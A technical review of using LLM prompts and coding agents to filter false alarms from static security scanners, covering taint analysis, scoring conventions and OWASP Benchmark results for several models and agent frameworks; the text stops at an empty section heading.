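# LLM agents as filters for false alarms in static application security testing

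## Why security scanners raise false alarms, and how a filter is scored

Static application security testing (SAST) searches a program's source code for security vulnerabilities without running the program. A SAST tool, or scanner, runs automatically, often whenever a developer submits a change, and returns a list of alerts. Each alert gives a file, a line and the kind of weakness the code there may contain. In a step called triage, a person then opens the file and decides whether the vulnerability is real. An alert on code that does not have the reported vulnerability is a false positive, or false alarm.

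False alarms usually far outnumber real findings, and several research groups and companies now use large language models for part of the triage. In the simplest setup, the model receives one prompt with the alert and some of the surrounding code, then returns a verdict. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It can open more files, search the repository or run a small program, and it reads the result before deciding. Experiments can show whether agents judge alerts better than single prompts do, but the results are hard to compare because researchers define false alarms differently and use the same terms, especially "recall", for opposite quantities.

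Two public catalogues supply much of the vocabulary. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns a number to each kind of weakness. For example, CWE-78 is command injection, where an attacker inserts text into a command that the operating system runs, and CWE-327 is the use of weak cryptography. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual known vulnerabilities in particular pieces of software. A scanner can attach a CWE number to any alert, but a flaw has a CVE number only if someone has reported it and the catalogue has listed it.

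### How a scanner works

The simplest scanners match patterns. A rule might match every call to a function that runs an operating-system command, or the name of an outdated encryption algorithm. Feiglin and Dar (2026) point out in *SASTBENCH*, a benchmark for triage agents, that such a pattern can show where user input may lead to command execution, but that deciding whether an attacker could exploit the spot requires understanding the surrounding program.

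More capable scanners track how data moves through a program. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin*, a manual page for the company's scanner CodeQL, describes the parts of this analysis. A source is a place where untrusted input enters the program, such as a network connection. A sink is a place where that input could do damage, such as a method that sends a query to a database. Taint tracking searches for a path from a source to a sink. It labels the incoming value as tainted, passes the label on to whatever the program computes from that value, and raises an alert if the label reaches a sink.

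Part of the path may run through library code that is not in the repository, so CodeQL relies on summaries of what library methods do. The summary for Java's string-joining method, for instance, records that the joined string is tainted if either original string is. If a summary is missing, CodeQL may fail to trace the whole path and miss a vulnerability. CodeQL also raises false alarms when a project has its own routine for checking or cleaning input and CodeQL has no description of it, because it still treats the input as tainted after the routine has made it safe.

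Even with perfect models, the analysis would have to approximate. The LLVM compiler project's introduction, *Data flow analysis*, describes the technique as drawing conclusions about all paths through a program, and a large program has far too many to examine one at a time. Semgrep, which makes another widely used scanner, documents what it gives up to keep the tool light and fast. The engine considers every potential path, including paths that no execution can take, and does not track the individual elements of arrays and other data structures. The company tells users to "expect both false positives and false negatives".

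Scanners approximate both to save time and to avoid missing bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent, traces false alarms to the pursuit of soundness, a guarantee that the analysis misses no bug of the kind it covers. A sound analysis has to assume the worst wherever the program's behaviour is unclear, for example when two names may refer to the same piece of memory. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which compares three agent frameworks as filters for false alarms, puts more weight on scale, noting that large companies run scanners over millions of lines of code and that the tools often trade precision for efficiency to get through it all. Giving up soundness does not eliminate false alarms, since Semgrep offers no such guarantee and still produces them.

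### A false alarm, step by step

A short Java program shows how the approximations lead to a wrong alert. BenchmarkTest00171 belongs to the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of 2,740 small test programs from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, about half of them vulnerable and half deliberately harmless. Xiong and Zhang use it as their opening example. The program does four things:

1. It reads a header from an incoming web request. Whoever sends the request chooses the text, so the value is tainted.
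2. It creates a map, a data structure that stores values under named keys. It puts a fixed piece of text under key A and the tainted text under key B.
3. It reads back the value under key A, which is the fixed text.
4. It adds that value to a command and passes the command to the operating system.

The command is the same no matter what the sender writes. CodeQL still reports that the command line "depends on a user-provided value", and Semgrep warns that untrusted input "might be injected into a command".

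Both messages result from how the taint label travels. The label enters the map with the value stored under key B. Semgrep does not track a map's elements separately, so anything the program then reads from the map can carry the label. CodeQL has a specific representation for data held in maps, but it has the same limit. GitHub's *Class DataFlow::MapValueContent*, the reference entry for that representation, defines it as "a reference through a map value" and lists no property for the key. The analysis therefore connects the tainted value put into the map with whatever value is read from it. The label then passes through the string concatenation and reaches the sink.

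A programmer can dismiss this alert by comparing two keys in one file. A model given a single prompt has the same evidence if the prompt includes the whole file. Checking other alerts requires seeing a helper class or a configuration setting stored elsewhere, so a model given only the flagged file must guess.

### What counts as a false alarm

BenchmarkTest00171 is harmless because it does not contain the flaw named in the alert. Alerts can also be harmless for other reasons, and the verdict "false positive" conflates three questions: whether the code matches the reported weakness, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether exploiting it would gain the attacker anything.

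A maintenance script that builds a system command from its own arguments fits the definition of command injection. But if only administrators can run the script, nobody gains anything by abusing it, because administrators can already run any command. Two reviewers who both read the code correctly could still disagree about the alert. One would mark it as true because it describes the code accurately, and the other would mark it as false because nobody is in danger.

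In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) reviewed 500 false alarms by hand, 50 from each of the ten CodeQL rules that produced the most false alerts on a set of Java projects. In 36.6% of them, the scanner had missed a check, a cleaning step or a condition that rules out the dangerous path. In 29.4% the code ran in a harmless setting, and in 27.6% the scanner lacked a model of whom the project trusts. Imprecise handling of concurrency and of sinks accounted for the rest. Context about setting and trust therefore explains 57% of the sample, more than faulty reasoning about paths and checks. These shares may not hold across all 19,456 false alerts from the ten rules, because each rule supplied a tenth of the sample, while a single rule, about user input reaching log files, produced 11,613 of the alerts.

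For each case, the reviewers recorded where the code runs, who controls the input, what kind of value that person controls, whether the value reaches the sink, and what protection is in between. A filter would need mostly the same evidence, much of which is outside the flagged line.

Whether code triggers an alert depends partly on policy. GitHub lets users choose a threat model, which is the set of inputs that the analysis treats as unsafe. The default covers data from the network. If a user adds local files, command-line arguments, environment variables or database contents, unchanged code that previously raised no alert can raise one.

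A study scores the filter's verdicts against a set of labels, called the ground truth, and these labels determine which of the three questions the filter has to answer. Xiong and Zhang describe false positives as warnings that are "not exploitable in practice", which depends on what an attacker can do. But when they labelled alerts from real projects, their annotator counted an alert as true if the code matched the alert's description and category. The OWASP Benchmark's labels similarly record whether a program contains one particular weakness. Under such labels, a model that reasons soundly about whether an attacker could exploit the code can still be marked wrong, and giving it more files to read will not help.

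### How noisy scanners are

The most widely circulated figure, that 91% of flagged issues were false alarms, comes from Ghost Security (2025), a company that sells AI-based triage and published the results as an argument for its own method. According to Help Net Security's *91% noise*, a news summary of the report, the company scanned public GitHub projects written in Go, Python and PHP for SQL injection, command injection and arbitrary file upload. The scans flagged 2,116 issues, of which 180 were real.

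Command-injection alerts in Python projects built on the Flask framework dominate that average. They made up 1,166 of the total, and only six were real. Without them, 174 of the remaining 950 alerts were real, and the false share drops to about 82%. The labels also reflect a strict standard of exploitability. An alert counted as real only if the code was reachable, a user controlled the input and no protection made the flaw unexploitable. An AI pipeline, the kind of product the company sells, ran these checks, and human analysts made the final call.

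The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no product to sell, runs the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), where toolmakers run their scanners on a common set of programs and NIST's staff assess the output. Feiglin and Dar cite a 2018 NIST report, which estimated that 8% to 30% of findings are true security findings, depending on the programming language. The other 70% to 92% are not all false alarms in the strict sense, because a warning can correctly identify a bug that doesn't affect security. The estimate is also several years old. For the main track of the next exposition, NIST planted realistic vulnerabilities in large programs and announced that it would analyse only the warnings related to them. This design measures what scanners find but gives no new estimate of their overall noise.

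Company figures fall in a similar range. At Tencent, developers examined each alarm during code review, and a second group of reviewers checked their decisions. Du and colleagues drew 433 alarms from those records and found that 328 (76%) were false. The 433 alarms concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero, which are programming errors but only sometimes security flaws. Red Hat (2026), introducing a triage system it built with NVIDIA, says false positives can make up more than 80% of SAST results.

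The labelling rule can further raise the measured share of false alarms. Before their manual review, Sajadi and colleagues counted a result as true only if it touched the code behind a CVE already on record for that version of the project. Under that rule, the ten noisy queries produced eight true results and more than 52,000 false ones. Some of the results counted as false may be real flaws that nobody has registered. Evidence from NIST and Tencent makes it reasonable to expect that at least seven in ten alerts will not be real security problems, but a more exact figure holds only for a particular scanner, language and rule set.

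### What the noise does to developers

Developers who face long lists of mostly false alerts stop giving each one proper attention, a condition known as alert fatigue. In *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a literature review, over two-thirds of the papers reported false positives as a recurring complaint, nearly twice as many as reported the next most common problem, poor output. The review describes how developers spend hours on an issue that turns out to be nothing, then trust the tool less and get less done. According to Sajadi and colleagues, most developers expect a false-positive rate below 15–20% before they adopt a scanner, far lower than any rate measured above.

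Many teams respond to false alarms by adding suppressions, which are instructions to ignore particular alerts. Xiong and Zhang cite a finding that 50.8% of suppressions are "useless" because the code has since changed and they no longer hide anything. If a real vulnerability later appears in the same place, a leftover suppression may hide it.

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research on security testing, describes a study by Christakis and Bird in which developers at Microsoft said they would tolerate some missed bugs if false alarms fell substantially. An automatic filter involves the same trade-off because it can remove real bugs along with false alarms, so its score has to show how many of each it removes.

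### Scoring a filter

Suppose that a scanner produces 100 alerts, 80 of them false and 20 real, and that a filter sorts them as follows.

| | Filter dismisses | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The removal rate is the share of false alarms that the filter correctly dismisses, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The retention rate is the share of real vulnerabilities that it keeps, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Both rates are needed, because a filter could reach 100% removal by dismissing every alert, or 100% retention by dismissing none. If a filter dismissed alerts at random, the two rates would add up to 100% on average, so a sum close to 100% means that the filter is hardly better than chance at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

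Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 78% here. It is a poor measure of a filter when one class is much larger than the other. Dismissing all 2,116 of Ghost Security's alerts unread would have been 91% accurate but missed all 180 real vulnerabilities.

Precision is the share of a filter's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it catches. Both depend on which class a study treats as positive, and studies differ on this. Feiglin and Dar treat the real vulnerability as the positive. Precision is then the share of kept alerts that are real (18 of 38, or 47%, in the table), and recall is the retention rate (90%). Xiong and Zhang, in their experiments on real projects, treat the false alarm as the positive, because the task is to find alerts that a team can safely discard. Precision is then the share of dismissed alerts that were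 false (60 of 62, or 97%), and recall is the removal rate (75%). For the same 100 verdicts, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.62 under Feiglin and Dar's convention and 0.85 under Xiong and Zhang's.

A reader who misses the switch can think a high recall means that few vulnerabilities were lost, when it means only that many alerts were removed. For the OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang also measure the false-positive rate after filtering, where lower is better. In the table, that rate is 20 of 80, or 25%.

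Precision also depends on the proportion of real to false alerts. If half the alerts are real and half are false, the same filter, with its removal rate of 75% and retention rate of 90%, has a dismissal precision of 88% instead of 97%. Noisier scanners therefore make a filter's dismissals look safer. Removal and retention rates don't depend on this proportion, so they are better for comparing studies, as long as the alerts are about equally hard to judge.

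The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Feiglin and Dar use as their main score, draws on all four counts at once. Multiply the two correct counts, subtract the product of the two wrong counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

MCC = (60 × 18 − 20 × 2) / √(80 × 20 × 62 × 38) ≈ 0.54

The result ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and 0 is no better than chance. It is the same whichever class is treated as positive. It does not show which kind of error the filter makes, so a team worried about missed vulnerabilities still needs the retention rate.

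Any of these rates can also rest on very few cases. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote CodeQL's queries to screen out the false-alarm patterns they had found, with no language model judging the alerts. The new queries removed 81.8% of the 500 false alarms they were based on, but only 15.8% of all the paths and locations the original queries reported. They kept seven of the eight known vulnerabilities, a retention rate of 87.5%, and one more loss would have lowered it to 75%.

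## How a single prompt and an agent judge an alert

The designs that researchers have tested differ mainly in what selects the code the model reads. A plain prompt contains only the alert and the flagged file. For an enriched prompt, a conventional program first searches the repository and adds code that seems relevant. An agent chooses which files to read, one at a time, as it works on the alert.

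### The plain prompt

Xiong and Zhang use a plain prompt as the baseline for their comparison of agents. The prompt assigns the model the role of security reviewer and includes the scanner's raw findings, the full source code of the flagged file and an outline of the repository. The model has to return a verdict from this material. It may learn from the outline that a helper class exists, but it cannot open the class to read its code.

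This is enough for BenchmarkTest00171, but not for an alert whose explanation is in another file. The model then has to guess, and it can keep a false alarm on the list or dismiss a real vulnerability.

### Prompts enriched by program analysis

The forerunner of the enriched designs is LLM4SA, which Wen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Inspecting Thousands of Static Bug Warnings with Large Language Model*, built for memory errors and similar bugs in C and C++. A whole project would not fit into the prompts of the time, so LLM4SA copies what a developer does and concentrates on a few functions around the warning:

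1. It starts from the program lines that the warning names.
2. It follows two kinds of link from those lines. A data dependence connects a statement to another that uses its result, and a control dependence connects a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs.
3. It collects every function that contains a linked statement and puts these functions into the prompt with the warning.
4. It tells the model to reason step by step. In one version it also adds three worked examples of the same kind of bug.
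5. It asks for several answers and accepts a verdict only if at least 70% of them agree. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

A warning in the Zephyr operating system shows why the surrounding functions matter. The flagged function uses a pointer that can be null, which would crash the program. But the call that passes the null pointer also passes a size of zero, and a check on the size then stops the program from reaching the flagged line, so this call can't cause the crash.

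On 11 real applications, three scanners produced 1,894 warnings, 41 of which pointed to real bugs. With GPT-3.5 and worked examples in the prompt, LLM4SA removed 56% of the false alarms and kept 38 of the real bugs (93%). Without the examples, it removed 39% of the false alarms and kept 29 of the real bugs (71%). These totals add up the three scanners' separate results, so a bug that two scanners found may count twice. The code in the prompt was the same both times, so explaining the task better improved both rates.

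LLM4SA also removed 63% of the false alarms in three embedded operating systems and kept all 13 real bugs. The labels there are less certain because Wen and colleagues relied on a PhD student who reviewed all 749 warnings in six hours, about half a minute each.

Most of the 9,547 warnings in the study came from a third source, Juliet, a NIST suite of small artificial programs. LLM4SA without worked examples judged 79.5% of the Juliet warnings correctly, counting "unknown" as wrong. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that about 84% of those warnings were real. A filter that kept every warning would therefore have been right more often.

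Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM*, objected that LLM4SA includes irrelevant lines by supplying whole functions, yet omits the definitions of global variables and external functions. Their system, LLM4FPM, first locates every file that the flagged code refers to, then selects individual lines. In a sample of 50 warnings from real projects, experts confirmed 43 as false alarms, and LLM4FPM dismissed 37 of these (86%). The sample contained no confirmed real bug, as Deshapriya and colleagues note, so it cannot be used to calculate a retention rate.

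### ZeroFalse

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) reports the strongest results for a single prompt. Its system, also called ZeroFalse, starts from the path CodeQL reports between a source and a sink. It finds the method containing each step, fills in the lines between neighbouring steps, and adds the arguments and return values wherever the path crosses from one method to another. Notes along the path show what each operation does to the tainted value.

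The prompt then adds guidance for the alert's CWE category. A rubric of 10 to 20 rules lists risky patterns, safe practices and operations that people often mistake for protection. The model may use only the code in the prompt and must not assume how missing code behaves. Its answer has four fields: whether the alert is a false positive, whether the code cleans the input, whether an attack is feasible, and how confident the model is.

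Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten language models on two sets of CodeQL alerts. The first had 1,974 alerts on the OWASP Benchmark, 525 of them false. The second, OpenVuln, had 58 alerts from old versions of seven open-source Java projects with known vulnerabilities. Of these, 35 were labelled false and 23 real by comparison with the later fixes.

The study reports the removal rate as recall. It does not give retention rates, but they can be calculated from the published precision and the number of alerts. The table shows six of the ten models.

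| Underlying model | OWASP removal | OWASP retention | OpenVuln removal | OpenVuln retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | 86% | 99% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 99% | 23% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 84% | 97% | 91% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 95% | 94% | 78% |

Grok 4 removed six in seven false alarms on both sets and lost almost no real vulnerabilities, without opening any files. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched Grok 4 on the OWASP Benchmark but dismissed only 8 of the 35 false alarms from real projects. The small model gpt-oss-20b removed the most false alarms on both sets, but it also dismissed 5 of the 23 real vulnerabilities in OpenVuln.

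The OpenVuln figures are based on only 23 real vulnerabilities and 35 false alarms. A filter that wrongly dismisses an average of one real vulnerability in ten would still keep all 23 about 9% of the time. The Keycloak and JSPWiki projects supplied 29 of the false alarms and none of the real vulnerabilities, so a model could do well partly by telling projects apart. Deshapriya and colleagues add that the code and its fixes were public and may have been in the models' training data. They also object to the labels, because a fix for one vulnerability does not prove that the other alerts in the same project are harmless.

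Eight of the ten models had an F1 score of 0.04 or lower on the OWASP Benchmark's alerts for weak cryptography (CWE-327), which means that they correctly dismissed almost none of the 54 false alarms. Judging these alerts requires deciding whether an algorithm is strong enough, and a trace of an attacker's input helps little with that.

To measure what the enrichment added, the study ran the same models with a plain prompt that had no trace and no CWE guidance. The enriched prompt gave a higher F1 score for seven of the ten models on the OWASP Benchmark and for nine of ten on OpenVuln. On OpenVuln, GPT-5's score rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.62 to 0.37. On the OWASP Benchmark, the plain prompt already included the whole test file, so the gains there must come mostly from the trace and the guidance. On OpenVuln, the plain prompt included only five lines on either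 side of each step, so both the code and the guidance changed, and their effects cannot be separated.

Because of these differences, a study that compares an agent only with a plain prompt may credit the agent with gains that a better prompt would also have produced. ZeroFalse's tests included no agent.

### The agent loop

Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and found it applied both to one model with tools and to whole teams of models with planners and critics. When a single model with tools judges a SAST alert, the loop runs like this:

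1. The agent framework sends the model the alert, the task and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a certain file.
3. The framework carries out the call and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and either calls another tool or gives its verdict.

Each tool supplies a different kind of evidence. Listing a directory shows which helper classes and configuration files exist. Opening a file lets the agent read its contents instead of guessing them. For example, the agent can open the header file that declares the largest number a C variable can hold.

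Searching for a symbol shows where else the program uses it. In one of Xiong and Zhang's cases, CodeQL reported an unused variable in the media player mpv, and the agent found a use 64 lines below the declaration. Running a command can settle questions that are easy to get wrong by reading the code, such as whether a condition made up of fixed numbers is always true. The agents opened files far more often than they ran commands.

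Some methods that researchers call agentic run the model for more rounds without giving it new evidence. Deshapriya and colleagues tested debate and self-consistency, which takes the most consistent of several answers. Neither method let the model explore the repository, and in most of their tests, neither improved the verdicts. Many of the warnings concerned code quality, such as missing comments, so the result applies only indirectly to security. Still, it suggests that an agent's usefulness does not come from thinking longer about the same few lines.

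Other designs give the model only some freedom. Some teams fix the stages of the investigation in advance and let the model work within each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that leaves the verdict to a static analyser called Frama-C/Eva. The model finds the relevant code and writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions under which that code runs. Frama-C/Eva then checks whether the error is possible.

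EVIDENT's test set was 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. EVIDENT removed between 49% and 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the underlying model, and kept all 40 bugs. The same study tested systems in which the model made the final decision, and these missed confirmed bugs with every model. EVIDENT's removal rates are well below ZeroFalse's best, though the two worked on different code and different kinds of error.

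### Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent

The three frameworks in Xiong and Zhang's comparison are general coding tools that were not designed for triage. Aider is a pair-programming assistant that runs in a terminal. OpenHands gives the model a workspace like a developer's, with an editor, a terminal and a browser. SWE-agent repairs faults in a repository without supervision and includes commands for navigating the code.

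Each framework received the scanner's warning, access to the code and the same instruction to decide whether the finding was real. The researchers switched off web browsing where they could, since an agent might find the benchmark's published answers online. To check whether this put the agents at a disadvantage, they tested OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 programs. It correctly dismissed 43 alerts without a browser and 41 with one.

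The frameworks differed greatly in how long they kept investigating. The table gives the average number of rounds per alert.

| Underlying model | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.0 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

Aider stopped after one round with every model, so it never used the result of one step to choose the next. It worked much like a single prompt, and Xiong and Zhang describe it as "closer to a prompting engine". If Aider beats the plain prompt on some set of alerts, the loop cannot be the reason. The difference more likely comes from how Aider assembles its prompt, or from chance. Only the OpenHands and SWE-agent results can show what repeated tool use adds.

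The underlying model also affects how long an agent investigates an alert. Under the same instructions, OpenHands averaged 27 rounds with DeepSeek Chat and about 7 with GPT-5. To interpret a result for OpenHands, readers therefore need to know which model it used.

### One alert, judged both ways

BenchmarkTest00866, another program from the OWASP Benchmark, shows what the loop can change. The alert concerns path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder by putting "../" in a file name. The program gets a value from a wrapper, a helper object around the incoming web request. It transforms the value, appends the result to a base directory name and uses the combined path to access a file.

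Given the plain prompt, the model called this a real vulnerability with high confidence. It reasoned that a request parameter passes through the transformation into the file path, where "../" would allow path traversal. That is a fair reading of the flagged file, but the model assumed that the wrapper, whose code is in a different file, returns what the user sent.

SWE-agent investigated the same alert in four steps:

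1. It opened the flagged file and worked out how the value travels to the file path.
2. It opened the helper class, SeparateClassRequest, and found that the method in question always returns the fixed text "bar". The user has no influence on it.
3. It looked up which class performs the transformation. A factory, meaning code that selects and creates objects for the rest of the program, makes that choice, so the agent read the factory, the selected class and a configuration file. Nothing there brought user input back in.
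4. It checked the base directory and found a fixed, safe location.

The complete path was therefore the same for every request, and the agent correctly dismissed the alert.

The benchmark made this easier than a real project would. The helper class describes the method as a safe source, and Iranmanesh and colleagues warn that the OWASP Benchmark contains comments and descriptive names of a kind that production code lacks. Still, the fixed return value alone would have been enough to judge the alert.

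A good enriched prompt might also have solved the case. LLM4SA follows dependences between program statements, which could have led it to the helper class and put the decisive line in the prompt. The configuration file is harder to find this way, because such an analysis has no particular reason to include it. Whoever builds an enriched prompt has to anticipate what kinds of evidence alerts will need, whereas an agent can work this out while investigating, provided that the model recognises what it is missing.

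### Why reading more could help or hurt

BenchmarkTest00866 supports the hopeful view that models keep false alarms because they lack evidence and will correct themselves once they can get it. Feiglin and Dar expect that agents with tools for exploring a repository will validate vulnerabilities accurately and greatly reduce the work left for people. If they are right, agents should help most with alerts whose explanation lies outside the flagged file.

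More context could also give the model more ways to be wrong. In BenchmarkTest00054, for example, the alert is about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek Chat correctly dismissed the alert because the program encodes its output. With SWE-agent, the same model kept the alert, citing error messages that might expose internal details, missing cookie settings and an unhandled exception, none of which is cross-site scripting. The model had moved from checking one alert to looking for any problem in the program.

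Extra material can also mislead a model that stays on the subject. Deshapriya and colleagues cite research in which models became less accurate as their input grew longer. The alert itself is evidence that may be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) observes that all such designs put static analysis results in the model's context as evidence, and tests how models react when that evidence is false or irrelevant.

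Dismissing a real bug is more dangerous than keeping a false alarm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* explains that one workable path is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning amounts to claiming that no possible run of the program triggers the error. An agent that finds a protective check in a distant file may dismiss the alert without noticing a second path that avoids the check. Reading more code could therefore raise the removal rate while lowering the retention rate.

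If missing evidence is the main problem, a single prompt containing exactly the files an agent opened should do as well as the agent, and even weaker models should benefit from tools. If misreading is the main problem, the benefit of tools should depend on the model, and some models should do worse with tools than without.

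## Results on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of purpose-written test programs

Xiong and Zhang's largest experiment compares agents against a single prompt on programs for which the correct answers are known. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5) judged the same alerts with the single prompt and with each of three agents (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent). If lack of evidence is the only reason they fail to dismiss false alarms, all three models should do better with an agent's tools. The figures here are from the later version of the study, which appeared in October 2026 at ISSTA, a software testing conference.

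### The programs and their labels

The OWASP Benchmark consists of 2,740 servlets, which are small Java programs that answer web requests. Each contains one possible flaw, which is real in 1,415 programs and a false alarm in the other 1,325. A spreadsheet in the project's main folder lists the category, CWE number and correct answer for every program, so researchers can score thousands of verdicts without reviewing code by hand.

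BenchmarkTest00205, an example that Iranmanesh and colleagues use, contains a fake flaw. The program reads a header from a web request and builds a list containing the word "safe", the header's text and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first item and puts the item now at position 1 into a database query. Java counts positions from 0, so position 1 holds "moresafe", and the header's text never reaches the query. If the program read position 0 instead, the flaw would be real. CodeQL does not track positions in the list, so it reports SQL injection.

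OWASP labels some programs harmless because nobody can exploit them, even though their code builds a query in an unsafe way. Some scanner makers think their tools should report the unsafe code anyway. Early versions of the benchmark also treated cookies as a harmless source for cross-site scripting, on the reasoning that an attacker would already need a cross-site scripting flaw to set the cookie. Several toolmakers disagreed, and in August 2015 OWASP removed those programs without deciding who was right.

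The label for an injection flaw depends on whether an attacker's text can reach the dangerous operation, while the label for weak cryptography depends on which algorithm the program uses, whether or not anyone could gain anything by breaking it.

### What the scanners reported

Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners over all the programs. The last column of the table is OWASP's score, the percentage of real flaws flagged minus the percentage of harmless programs flagged. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect tool scores 100.

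| Scanner | Real flaws flagged | Harmless programs flagged | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 29 |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 16 |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 1 |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 1 |

SonarQube flagged almost all of the test programs and Joern flagged almost none, and neither did much better than guessing. Joern probably flagged so few because its default rules for Java contain only seven detection functions.

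The scanners mostly raised the same false alarms. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube had 710 in common, and only 14 of CodeQL's 904 were unique to it. Keeping only the CodeQL alerts that a second scanner also reported would therefore have removed just 14 false alarms.

For the filtering experiment, Xiong and Zhang pooled the scanners' alerts, counting a harmless program as flagged if at least one scanner had flagged it. At least one scanner flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs, or 98.3%. The abstract gives this starting rate as "over 92%", which doesn't match the body of the study. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the best reduction, which was 92.1 percentage points.

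The false-alarm rate before filtering also depends on how researchers set up the scanners. Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026), in *QASecClaw*, ran Semgrep on the same 2,740 programs and got false alarms on 560 harmless ones (42.3%), far below Xiong and Zhang's 74.8%. The two studies differ most on weak randomness, where a program uses predictable numbers where it needs unpredictable ones. Xiong and Zhang report that both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged every harmless program in this class. Ameen and colleagues found no false alarms from Semgrep there, and Iranmanesh and colleagues found none from CodeQL. Different scanner rules could explain this, as could looser matching of alerts to the vulnerability each label covers. The disagreement matters because much of the agents' advantage comes from weak randomness.

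### False alarms left after filtering

Before filtering, 98.3% of all harmless programs had a false alarm. The table gives the share that still had one after filtering and, in brackets, the removal rate calculated from that share.

| Underlying model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% (77%) | 14.3% (85%) | 14.9% (85%) | 6.3% (94%) |
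| GPT-5 | 20.4% (79%) | 20.3% (79%) | 16.3% (83%) | 14.1% (86%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% (89%) | 13.2% (87%) | 15.8% (84%) | 13.1% (87%) |

Xiong and Zhang list a reduction beside each rate, such as 92.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent. They calculate these reductions in percentage points, by subtracting the final rate from 98.3%, so the figures are slightly lower than the removal rates.

Every setup removed at least three-quarters of the false alarms. SWE-agent improved on the plain prompt by 17 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 6 with GPT-5. With DeepSeek Chat, all three frameworks left more false alarms than the plain prompt, because the model began to report problems other than the one in the alert when it had more code to explore. SWE-agent and the plain prompt differed by only about 25 programs with DeepSeek, which is weak evidence of harm but counts against the idea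 that access to more files helps every model.

Repeated tool use also does not explain all of Claude Sonnet 4's improvement. Aider, which stopped after a single round, cut the model's remaining false alarms from 23.0% to 14.3%, about half of SWE-agent's total gain. OpenHands averaged 20 rounds and did no better than Aider. The results are clearer for GPT-5. Aider almost exactly matched the plain prompt, while both multi-round frameworks lowered the share of remaining false alarms by 4 to 6 points, so repeated tool use is a plausible cause of that gain.

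### Where the gains came from

With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent beat the plain prompt in 10 of the 11 kinds of weakness. The removal rate rose most for weak randomness, from 51.6% to 96.0%. For command injection, it rose from 69.9% to 98.4%.

SWE-agent removed about 220 more false alarms than the plain prompt. About 122 of these concerned weak randomness, because the benchmark has 275 harmless programs in that class. Without that class, the gap between SWE-agent and the plain prompt shrinks from 17 points to about 10. A team whose scanner raises no false alarms about randomness, as in the other two studies, could expect a gap closer to 10 points.

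OpenHands used the same model and also improved on randomness and command injection, but it did worse on insecure cookies and weak cryptography, where tracing an attacker's input helps little. A cookie is insecure here if the program omits the "Secure" setting, which stops a browser from sending the cookie over an unencrypted connection. The removal rate fell from 74.2% with the plain prompt to 32.3% for insecure cookies, and from 55.2% to 29.2% for weak cryptography.

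The same split was more extreme with DeepSeek Chat. SWE-agent raised the model's removal rate by 42 points for command injection but lowered it by 81 points for cookies and 64 for weak cryptography. The overall change was small because the gain in one group of alerts partly offset the larger loss in the other. A team could in principle send only injection alerts to the agent, but this study did not test that.

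GPT-5 had almost no such setbacks, but with the plain prompt it dismissed only 2 of the 116 false alarms about weak cryptography (1.7%). OpenHands and SWE-agent both raised this to just over 22%. Weak cryptography still made up nearly half of the false alarms that GPT-5 failed to dismiss when run with SWE-agent. For cross-site scripting, SQL injection, XPath injection (an attack on queries to XML data) and cookies, GPT-5 already dismissed nearly all the false alarms with the plain prompt, so there was little room for tools to help.

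An agent can also achieve a high removal rate in a single class by habitually dismissing that kind of alert. DeepSeek Chat with Aider removed 100% of the false alarms in two classes, cookies and weak cryptography. Only a test on real flaws of both kinds could show whether it had judged each alert or simply dismissed them all.

### Real vulnerabilities lost

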